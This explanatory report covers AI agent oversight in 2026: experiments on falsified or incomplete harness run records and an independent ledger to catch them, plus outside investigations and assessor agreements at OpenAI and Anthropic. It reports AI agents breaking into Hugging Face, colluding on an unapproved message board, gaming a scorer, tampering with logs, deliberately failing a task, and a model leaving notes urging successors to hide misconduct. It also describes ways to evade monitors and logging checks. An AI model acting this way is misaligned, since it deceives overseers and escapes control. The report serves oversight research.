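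Some of the endpoints tested in the 2024 audit have since been retired, as have ten of the fifteen models in the prompt-parsing study. Anyscale withdrew its endpoints in August 2024, after Gao and colleagues had tested them, so nobody can send them new prompts. Others can still try new statistical methods on the million saved answers that the team published from its wider research.

An old model name that still works can be more misleading than one that returns an error. A researcher who called Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 at Together AI in February 2026 without reading the changelog would have received answers from another model and could have published them under the wrong model's name. The original Mistral weights, however, are available for download.

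Outsiders depend on a company to keep the weights of models that exist only on its servers. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes it possible to rerun a test later but doesn't entitle outsiders to a rerun. If Anthropic agreed to repeat a disputed test on a retired model, outside researchers would still have to trust that it had loaded the right weights.

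## An experiment on whether outsiders can check an AI agent's run records

An outsider who knows exactly which model ran may still need to find out what it did. For an AI agent, the main evidence is the run record, and the harness that carries out the agent's tool calls also writes that record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone who was not present during a run can check the record afterwards.

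The first example is a fault in SWE-agent, a widely used open-source harness for coding agents. SWE-agent can handle only one tool call at a time. If a model's reply contains three, SWE-agent rejects the whole reply and sends back a message requesting a single call. When the model replies with one call, SWE-agent runs and saves it, but leaves the rejected reply and the rejection message out of the saved record. Every entry in the record is true, but nothing in it shows that two messages are missing.

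In the runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 19 of SWE-agent's 28 records lacked tool calls that the model had made. SWE-agent left out 37 of 412 calls altogether, mostly because the model had sent several at once or included an argument that SWE-agent rejects. SWE-agent had refused those calls, so their absence matters little to someone asking what the agent changed on the computer, but more to someone investigating whether it attempted something forbidden.

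### What a hash chain can prove

Developers often protect logs with a hash chain, which uses the same kind of fingerprint that RefusalBench published for its private prompts. The harness calculates each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash.

Suppose the first entry reads "agent runs the tests" and has the hash 7c1e (real hashes are much longer). The second entry reads "two tests fail". The harness joins that text to 7c1e and hashes the result, which gives b20a. It joins the third entry, "agent edits the file", to b20a and gets 44f9. If someone later changes the second entry to "all tests pass", its hash is no longer b20a, and the third entry no longer produces 44f9. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

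Whoever made the change could also recalculate every later hash so that the altered chain verifies. To rule this out, someone else has to hold a copy of the chain's final hash, taken before the change.

Even then, the chain shows only that the record has not changed since the harness wrote it. If the harness falsely writes "all tests pass", it calculates the hashes from that text, so they all match. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with aider, another open-source coding harness. They gave it a hash chain and made it write false records in 28 runs, and the chain passed verification every time. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply. In the other 14 it added a paragraph the model never wrote, claiming that the agent had rerun the whole test suite and every test had passed.

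*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a sealed-log system that makes any change to a recorded event detectable. It explicitly does not aim to guarantee a complete record, because some events may never reach the recorder.

Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only audit log, one of them with a checksum the software computes itself, and the other 13 keep no such log. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A second company's model agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that qualified. No person rechecked these 16 verdicts. The sample omits Claude Code because its source is not public. A company could also add outside logging on its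 own servers, which an audit of the published code would not reveal.

### What readers could tell from the records

A careful reader might still notice that a record is false. To test this, the researchers ran five harnesses on 14 coding tasks, eight based on real production failures and six from SWE-bench Verified. Each harness tried each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for at most seven minutes, for 140 runs in total. They then did another 140 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 84 with GPT-5.5, using only three of the harnesses for GPT-5.5.

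Three language models and a panel of volunteers read the records. They also received the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code, both of which the researchers had recorded independently of the harness. The readers had to describe the agent's steps, name the fault it was fixing, and judge whether anyone had altered the record.

For the last question, the researchers copied 115 records and altered each copy by removing, adding or rewriting one entry (for instance, turning a failed test into a pass). They refined their method until Claude Sonnet 5, shown an original and its copy side by side, could no longer pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro still picked correctly 61% of the time, so the changes remained somewhat detectable.

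| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered copies | Flagged unaltered originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel, by majority | 11 of 14 runs | 37% | 10% |

The first column overstates how much the readers learned from the records. Given only the two items from the researchers and no record, Claude identified the fault in 64% of runs. Claude was also the model running the agent in the 140 runs it read, though it did almost as well on records from the other two models.

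Dai and colleagues treat Claude as the best reader because Gemini flagged so many unaltered records. But the gap between the last two columns is about 44 percentage points for both models, so the choice depends on how serious a false alarm is. If 50 of 1,000 records were false, Claude would flag about 24 of them and 49 honest ones. Gemini would flag about 43 false records and almost 400 honest ones, so an auditor using either model would spend most of the time on honest records.

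The models also overstated how much of their evidence was corroborated. They had to quote the passages behind each answer and label each passage as corroborated if it was something other than the agent's own words. Claude labelled 87% of its quotations as corroborated, but a mechanical check of who had written each passage put the figure at 69%. Gemini labelled 96% as corroborated and the check found 41%; for DeepSeek, the figures were 94% and 48%. The standard was lenient because it counted tool output that the harness itself saved. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material that the harness had not written, and all of that material was in the researchers' two items.

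Two of the models, Claude and DeepSeek, also read aider's 28 false records. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, neither could distinguish records with a missing reply from honest ones. Claude objected to the invented paragraph about passing tests in all 14 records that included it, none of which contained output from such a test run. But when the researchers asked only what had happened, Claude quoted that paragraph as the agent's own report every time.

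### A second ledger outside the harness

Every harness must call the model and act on a computer. Dai and colleagues' remedy was to place a logger at each of these points, outside the harness's control. One recorded every request to the model and every reply. The other recorded every process the agent started, every file it changed and, in later tests, each process's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. These entries form a ledger with its own hash chain and timestamps from a public service.

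A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. It reports anything in the ledger that is missing from the record as an omission, such as SWE-agent's refused reply. Anything in the record but not in the ledger is an invention or a rewrite. For aider's false records, the ledger contains the model's last reply but not the paragraph about passing tests, so the program reports that paragraph. The two comparisons caught all 28 of aider's falsehoods.

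The researchers next tried the method on records they had altered themselves.

| Records | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 runs, with the originals available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 (37 under the exemptions named beforehand) |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
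| GPT-5.5 runs, two harnesses added later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The DeepSeek runs were closer to an auditor's situation than the Claude runs, because the program was given one unfamiliar record without its original. But their false-alarm figure is less reliable, because the researchers adjusted the program after reading these records. Harnesses write some text that never passes through the model, such as the output of the last tool call, so the program needs a list of exemptions. The researchers extended that list, which reduced the false alarms from 37 to 1.

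The researchers fixed all the rules for the GPT-5.5 runs before any record existed, so these runs are a fairer test. The program raised no false alarms in 84 records, though the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 3.5%. When the program compared each of 199 honest records with the ledger from a different task, it flagged every one, so the rules were not too loose to flag anything. In 15 of the 84 records, the program also found tool calls that SWE-agent had really dropped.

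The ledger has to hold only about 1.08 times as much data as the record, although it took up 2.78 times as much space the way the researchers stored it. Logging delayed each model call by about a millisecond.

The researchers then gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules and the ledger and asked it to add entries to the record that would escape detection. It made 100 attempts. All 65 that contained new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence succeeded, because the program checked only whether the sentence appeared anywhere in the ledger. An agent's true statement that the tests had passed could therefore reappear after a later failure. A stricter version lets each ledger entry match only one entry in the record, with an exception for repeated tool outputs. It caught all 50 attempts in the second round but also flagged 2 of 21 honest records from a harness called cline.

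In another test, a modified harness changed failed test results into passes before either the model or the record received them. The logger on the model's side saved the same false results, but the exit codes exposed them in all 11 runs in which a test failed, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. The researchers had expected at least half of the 14 runs with the modified harness to end with the fault unrepaired. Only two did, because the model usually repaired it despite the false results.

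That was one of several failed predictions. Of the 59 that the researchers registered for the later experiments, 45 held as written, and they list every one that did not. Some of the misses show that results vary between harnesses. The researchers expected to find at least 90% of the rewrites in records from the harness opencode but found five of seven. Their registered script also found only three of the eight omissions in opencode's records, because it could not read the database format properly. The 52 of 56 in the table includes the other five omissions, which they found after decoding the data.

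The program cannot detect some false entries. The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger contains only its exit code, and the program does not check the prompts that a harness writes. The longest run lasted seven minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that work for days or in large groups.

### When one company keeps both accounts

The largest assumption is that whoever runs the ledger is honest. An operator who controls both the ledger and the harness could rewrite both to match. The GPT-5.5 experiment had a partial safeguard because the model's provider kept its own copies of the calls. The researchers retrieved copies of all 708 calls from the three original harnesses, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316, all of which also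 matched.

The provider's copies were useful because the provider and the researchers were separate organisations. When a developer tests its own agent on its own servers, it runs the model, the harness and any ledger, so the provider's copy is also one of the developer's own files. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes more generally that an append-only log, which allows additions but no changes, still requires trust in the operator if it runs within the operator's own systems.

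Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a short proof that better protection against tampering cannot show whether a log is complete. The proof compares two possible versions of the same month. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with a person's approval. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both, so an auditor who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict. Signing the log or depositing a copy with an outsider doesn't help, because the log would still contain the same two entries.

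The proof also shows why it is easier to refute a claim than to support it. Suppose a firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends. One authenticated email without an approval refutes that claim, provided the approval log is complete. To support the claim, an auditor must get an independent list of all the emails and match each one to an approval. In Zhao's made-up example, the agent's signed log passes verification and contains three emails, but the firm's mail gateway delivered four. This mismatch does not prove that the agent sent the fourth email, because a person may have sent it from the same account.

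The agent and the mail gateway in this example belong to the same firm, and the proof assumes that the gateway's team keeps honest records. The firm's own auditor can reasonably assume this, but a regulator or journalist checking the firm would have to treat both logs as the company's own account. The EU AI Act does not solve this problem. It requires logging for high-risk systems, but Zhao notes that it does not specify which records would prove a given claim.

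### Who could keep the second ledger

A customer can keep the record of an agent's run when the harness runs on the customer's own computer. The customer can log the traffic with the company's model as the researchers did, although some of what the company returns may be encrypted, as with OpenAI's compaction. If the agent runs in the company's cloud, the customer receives only what the company chooses to export. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) proposes exports that customers can verify with independent software. It also warns against assuming that a set of valid entries is the whole record, a mistake it reports correcting in its own system.

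People or organizations affected by an agent's actions may also have a record of them. When Anthropic's Mythos 5 created a GitHub account during UK AISI's tests in July 2026, GitHub could log the event independently of both the institute and Anthropic. But a website or mail server can log only the actions that reach it, so no such outside record exists if an agent never leaves the company's sandbox.

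A third possibility is a notary, a separate party that certifies the traffic between an agent's harness and the services it calls. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes such a system, which removes the need to trust whoever runs the harness but assumes that the model's provider behaves correctly. It would help someone check a small company that builds an agent on OpenAI's model, but it would help much less with OpenAI's own agent, because OpenAI would run both the harness and the model.

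*HANSARD* (2026) proposes placing loggers inside the system, at points an agent must pass through to do anything, and keeping the loggers' signing keys in sealed hardware. Each logger numbers its entries, so if entry 43 follows entry 41, an outsider can tell that entry 42 is missing without knowing what it contained. The numbering doesn't reveal activity on a channel that has no logger, so someone still has to confirm that the loggers cover every channel.

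For safety tests, the simplest arrangement may already exist. When an outside evaluator such as UK AISI runs the harness and the developer serves the model, both can log the same traffic, and neither controls the other's copy. They would only need to keep both logs and compare them. In a developer's internal tests, an outside assessor could run the logger, which would give later investigators a record to compare with the company's files. Such a record would have been useful to those who examined OpenAI's logs in 2026.

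### What public logs add

The web already has a system of public append-only logs, called Certificate Transparency. A certificate links a web address to a cryptographic key so that a browser can confirm it has reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates. If they issue one to the wrong person, that person could impersonate the site.

According to Certificate Transparency's own guide, a certificate authority sends a preliminary version of each certificate to several logs run by different organisations before issuing it. Each log returns a receipt, which is a signed promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours. Chrome and Safari require at least two receipts. Each log combines the hashes of all its certificates in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until it has a single hash for the whole log. Anyone can use the signed versions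 of that hash to check that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

A log operator could still show different versions of the log to different people. *NovaFabric* (2026), which applies the same ideas to agent records, guards against this by having independent witnesses sign each new version before anyone accepts it.

The logs let interested parties, particularly those named in the certificates, detect wrongly issued certificates but do not prevent them, according to *RFC 9162*, a specification from the IETF, the internet's main standards body. Detection still requires someone to check the logs. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that one authority issued twelve certificates for the company's 1.1.1.1 address without permission. Cloudflare learned of them from outside reports about a year and a half after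 the first was issued in February 2024.

An AI developer could publish one combined hash for each day's run records while keeping the records private. If a regulator later obtained the records, it could confirm that nobody had changed or deleted any of them since that day. This would be useful after an incident, when the developer might be tempted to alter or delete records. The hash would not have revealed the tool calls that SWE-agent dropped, because those never entered the records.

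Certificate Transparency deals with omissions better because browsers require receipts and the owner of a site knows which certificates it requested. An AI service could copy part of this by sending a receipt with every answer. Customers' software would reject answers without one, and customers could later check that their requests were in the public log. A developer's internal safety tests have no customers to hold the receipts, so the second record would have to come from an outsider the company lets in.

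## Outside investigators and assessors inside OpenAI in 2026

When one developer runs the model, the harness and the log, outsiders learn more only if that developer gives someone access. OpenAI did this twice in the summer of 2026, when researchers from two safety non-profits worked at its offices, and in November it signed agreements with four organisations for further work. OpenAI calls the people from these four organisations embedded assessors because they work under contract within its systems. What the public learns from them depends on which records they may read, which employees they may question and what they may publish.

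### Six days with the Hugging Face records

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents behaved, based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra belong to METR, which had also measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. Ryan Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research and worked for METR on contract.

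The three worked from OpenAI's logs, including the agents' messages to one another and their chains of thought. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes one agent's thought, "We should obey collective". The agent first tried to delay, then apparently agreed to an experiment in which it would fail its own task.

OpenAI decided how long the investigators could stay and which dates they could study. It first gave them two days and later invited them back twice, according to a second article in Mother Jones. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited the scope to the week of the attack, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months. Greenblatt also says OpenAI set the scope as 7 to 13 July, but Wijk and colleagues list 26 June to 13 July at the top of their report. OpenAI's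 own technical report covers the whole two months, but in less depth, and has 38 pages to METR's 91.

METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents took less than four hours to find a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept their cheats, and the attack became part of that effort.

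The agents also tried to tamper with logs. The investigators know this because some trace of the attempts survived. A completely successful deletion might have left no trace, and nobody outside OpenAI kept a separate record to compare the logs with.

### An AI model as the investigators' reader

The logs were too long for three people to read. Reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take about 194 hours, not counting the agents' reasoning, and three people working eight hours a day for six days have only 144 hours. The investigators concluded that a manual analysis was "completely infeasible" in the time they had, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

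Sol performed poorly as an investigator. Greenblatt wrote that the analysis agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. One of the investigators, half in earnest, called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". Wijk told reporters that the main problem was credulity, since the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed the model reading it. For instance, if an agent had written that it needed access to a server to repair a fault, a credulous model might report a repair without considering that the explanation could be an excuse.

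Sol might also have protected agents like itself. The investigators did not notice it lying, but they wrote that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but he does not expect that to remain true of future models.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. A simple program can count messages and accounts, so a figure such as 70,000 need not depend on any model's judgement. Deciding whether an agent joined the attack requires interpreting what it wrote. The agents' motives are harder still to establish, and readers have to rely on how carefully the investigators checked Sol's conclusions about them.

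Six days was also too short to settle why the models behaved as they did. METR has set out what a full investigation of such an incident should cover, and The Decoder reports two main parts. Investigators would first establish the facts, such as which models took part, which safeguards were on, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the causes, for example by tracing the behaviour to particular training runs, and ask whether the developer's planned fixes would address them. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, although a narrower one, such as the August investigation, could give the public the basic facts sooner.

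The investigators did have good terms for publication. Their report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to take the investigators' word for this, but if it is true, OpenAI did not remove a central finding without disclosure.

### A second visit with deeper access and a thinner public report

Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each also sent a researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two received internal code and documentation and spoke with some of the technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

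They found several vulnerabilities. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. Another might have let OpenAI's Codex get around its security restrictions and act with all its user's permissions. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the patches when they published their summary on 22 October.

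OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had redacted. They expect more openness in future work. The monitoring team saw more of OpenAI's systems than the team on the other visit did, but could say less about them.

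This work helped OpenAI by revealing faults that its own staff had missed. The summary gives outsiders weak evidence that the monitor works now, because the researchers assessed it as it stood on or before 21 July and OpenAI was already expanding it during their visit.

### The September pledges and Anthropic's first steps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their laboratories permanently and give them access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman's phrase, "employee-like access".

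Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator, then announced an arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may tell them anything they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, except customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

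The publication terms are unusually favourable to the evaluator. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it cannot veto METR's reports and may demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may tell readers what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified, but may not reveal the information itself.

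Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than it gives METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, with METR alone in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and may publish without permission.

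Anthropic compares the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs uses the same comparison to criticize the scheme in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argues that banks get whole teams of examiners and follow decades-old procedures, while six people with an employee's access will face as many documents as an employee does and leave many of them unread. It seems more important that Anthropic offered METR this access voluntarily, whereas a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

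### The four agreements of 16 November

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive the people who build and use them. Transluce and Goodfire are research labs that build tools for examining models, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that AI companies had signed in September.

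The table sets out the reported terms, with METR's arrangement at Anthropic in the last row for comparison.

| Assessor | What it may examine | Size and length | Who chooses | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, training results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Six people, four months | OpenAI picks the employees Apollo may question; Apollo can suggest names | Two reports, after redaction; employees' statements only under special conditions |
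| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitor records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not reported | METR sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI agrees to | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Approved models and safety documents, to find gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Not reported | OpenAI approves the researchers Transluce may question | Findings, after redaction |
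| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity, including during training | Not reported | Not reported | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems comparable to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Six people; length not reported | Any employee may share information outside the excluded categories | Its own assessments, with no veto and narrow redactions |

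A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, so records of that stage can show whether OpenAI accidentally rewarded bad behaviour.

In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessor's team, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

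### What Apollo will try to establish

Apollo's project has the most detailed public terms. It concerns subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* refers to a recent example, OpenAI's own finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training for future versions of itself, advising them to hide errors and misconduct from users.

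In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess: training gave the models no incentive for subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, the models have not attempted it during internal use, and OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt.

Apollo can test the first claim by looking at what OpenAI rewarded during training, which no outsider could work out from the finished model. It can investigate the second by running its own tests, although Apollo and OpenAI have found that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

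The claim about internal use is the hardest to support because, as Zhao proved, an assessor can't establish from logs alone that they are complete. The agreement also limits Apollo to particular models and periods. Apollo can probably report at most that it found no attempts in the records it received.

The fourth claim depends on the models writing out their reasoning. If future models do more of their reasoning without words, a favourable answer for today's models won't apply to them.

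Before the pilot, Apollo Research had argued that outsiders should routinely examine the training process, because tests of the final model are not enough to assess the risk of scheming (a model hiding its real aims from its developers). It proposed that they examine intermediate checkpoints, records of training attempts, reward signals, training data and the developer's response to warning signs. The November agreement includes most of these for the models it covers. Under its terms, Apollo will see much more than a tester who receives a finished model a few weeks before release.

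### Redaction and company attestation

OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo if providing it is technically infeasible or would create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable. Before publication, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not because the conclusion is embarrassing. Apollo may explain how each redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

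Suppose Apollo concludes that one training environment rewarded models for hiding failed tests, and quotes three transcripts as evidence. OpenAI could require Apollo to remove the transcripts because they reveal how the environment works. The published report would still contain the conclusion and a note about the missing evidence, but readers couldn't check the conclusion against the transcripts.

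A stricter rule covers conversations with employees. Apollo can publish information based on them only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in writing, which is a company attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for a week in September. Apollo could look for gaps in the monitor's records and publish any it found. If it found none, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement about monitoring, but presumably not what the engineer had said.

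This rule has a reasonable purpose. People misremember, and one engineer may not know that a second monitor was running. A company attestation also gives the public something more reliable than an informal remark, because the company would have to answer for the statement if it proved false.

This drawback applies only to facts that no log contains, since Apollo can find recorded events without the engineer. For unrecorded events, the engineer may be the only source, and publication then depends on the company whose conduct is in question. Asking for attestation may also reveal who spoke, because only a few people might have known about the monitor.

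### How far the terms fall short of employee access

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system staff use to discuss their work. She asks readers to imagine an employee who had no Slack and could discuss the company only with colleagues on an approved list.

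An assessor with a list of documents can check the claims those documents address. Reading ordinary Slack conversations may also reveal a problem that nobody thought to put on the list, and Von Arx says that talking to employees helps expose blind spots too. During the Hugging Face investigation, Greenblatt exchanged messages with an OpenAI employee on the company's Slack, so the new arrangements may be narrower than the old one in this respect.

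OpenAI has also agreed to less than METR's published standard. In October, METR proposed a method for outside experiments on unreleased models. Mother Jones quotes METR's view that evaluators should ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than the proposal. OpenAI chose the largest training run for the assessment, though METR can choose what to look for in it.

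Apollo has also called for more access. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo wants employee-level access, including to every relevant record, even those a developer would prefer to hide, so that its assessment can be truly independent. The article cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, which tests whether models resist being shut down. He argues that only training records can show whether a developer trained a model specifically to do well on such a test. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step, and considers permission from OpenAI to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal.

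OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and says it expects these relationships to deepen. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's outside assurance work, wrote that assessors are getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question.

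That answers part of the criticism. To study a defined question, such as whether one training run rewarded deception, an assessor needs the records of that run far more than a staff badge, and METR and Apollo will have many of those records. But this doesn't show that OpenAI kept Altman's pledge, because he did not promise access suited to a defined question. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned work but concludes that OpenAI has not kept the promise.

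*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper from January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for comparing such arrangements. They run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The six-day investigation of one incident was narrower than an audit of a whole system. Apollo's four-month engagement at OpenAI is closest to AAL-1, because it has an end date and covers agreed models and claims. METR's position at Anthropic goes further, since its staff can follow a question from one team to the next and Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It is still far from AAL-4 because METR's staff, like the assessors at OpenAI, mostly read records that the company keeps, and a company determined to mislead them could leave something out.

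### The dismissals of October

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* gives the full statement, in which the company's research leaders say the breach of trust goes beyond what the researchers have described. They also say that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that they do not discuss individual cases in public.

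Korbak says a manager told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and never put the reason in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as writing, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He and Korbak had been arguing within the company against model designs that would make an agent's reasoning harder to read, and they believe they were fired for it.

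*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, an article by Wall Street Journal reporters published in Hindustan Times, adds details about the company's case. On 1 September, a news site reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation, and Balesni says its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source. They asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved Signal for these chats, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the site.

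Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access, and that she later opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. The spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders can't tell which side is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, and employees who fear for their jobs will tell an assessor less, even if the fear is unjustified. He wants companies to write clear rules for contact with auditors.

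The November agreement with Apollo does require that, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, they involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees at least know the rule, and someone who follows it shouldn't later be accused of using an unapproved channel. But the company hears about the contact first, which is likely to discourage anyone whose concern is about the company.

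OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR, though a smaller one than METR had proposed. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. He now describes Altman's September promise as "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to abandon quietly.

### Security as a reason to limit access

Reuters reported in October that companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. The worry is reasonable, and the risk is greatest for information that is easy to remember. Nobody can memorise a model's weights, but an experienced researcher could learn enough in one meeting to describe a new architecture to a competitor.

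This explains why Anthropic, citing a high risk of leaks, excludes architecture details even from METR's wide access. The dispute at OpenAI was partly about whether new architectures would make models' reasoning harder to monitor. METR can read the reasoning that Anthropic's current models write, but without those details it may be unable to find out whether a planned design would hide more of it.

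Escorts and company devices, as in the summer pilot, make copying harder and do little to the assessor beyond causing inconvenience. Limits on which files assessors may open restrict them more. Apollo Research itself follows the principle of least privilege, under which as few people as practical see sensitive information. That works when an assessor knows which files it needs, but someone looking for a problem the company has overlooked does not know this in advance and needs to browse, as an employee can.

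A company could meet both concerns by letting one or two vetted people browse widely and requiring them to justify each file they share with the rest of their team. OpenAI approves the members of the assessor's team, which serves the same security purpose but also lets the company exclude a critic. Readers would have some protection against that if OpenAI had to give a security reason for each rejection and the assessor could publish the number of rejections.

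### Who pays the assessors

An assessor with full access may still hesitate to criticise a customer. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

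Anthropic lists financial and operational independence among the conditions for a good evaluator. The arrangement with Accenture is hard to reconcile with that condition. Anthropic acknowledges, however, that standards for funding are not settled, and it has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Even if money doesn't change an assessor's findings, readers of a mild report from a business partner can't tell whether the company was safe or the partner held back criticism.

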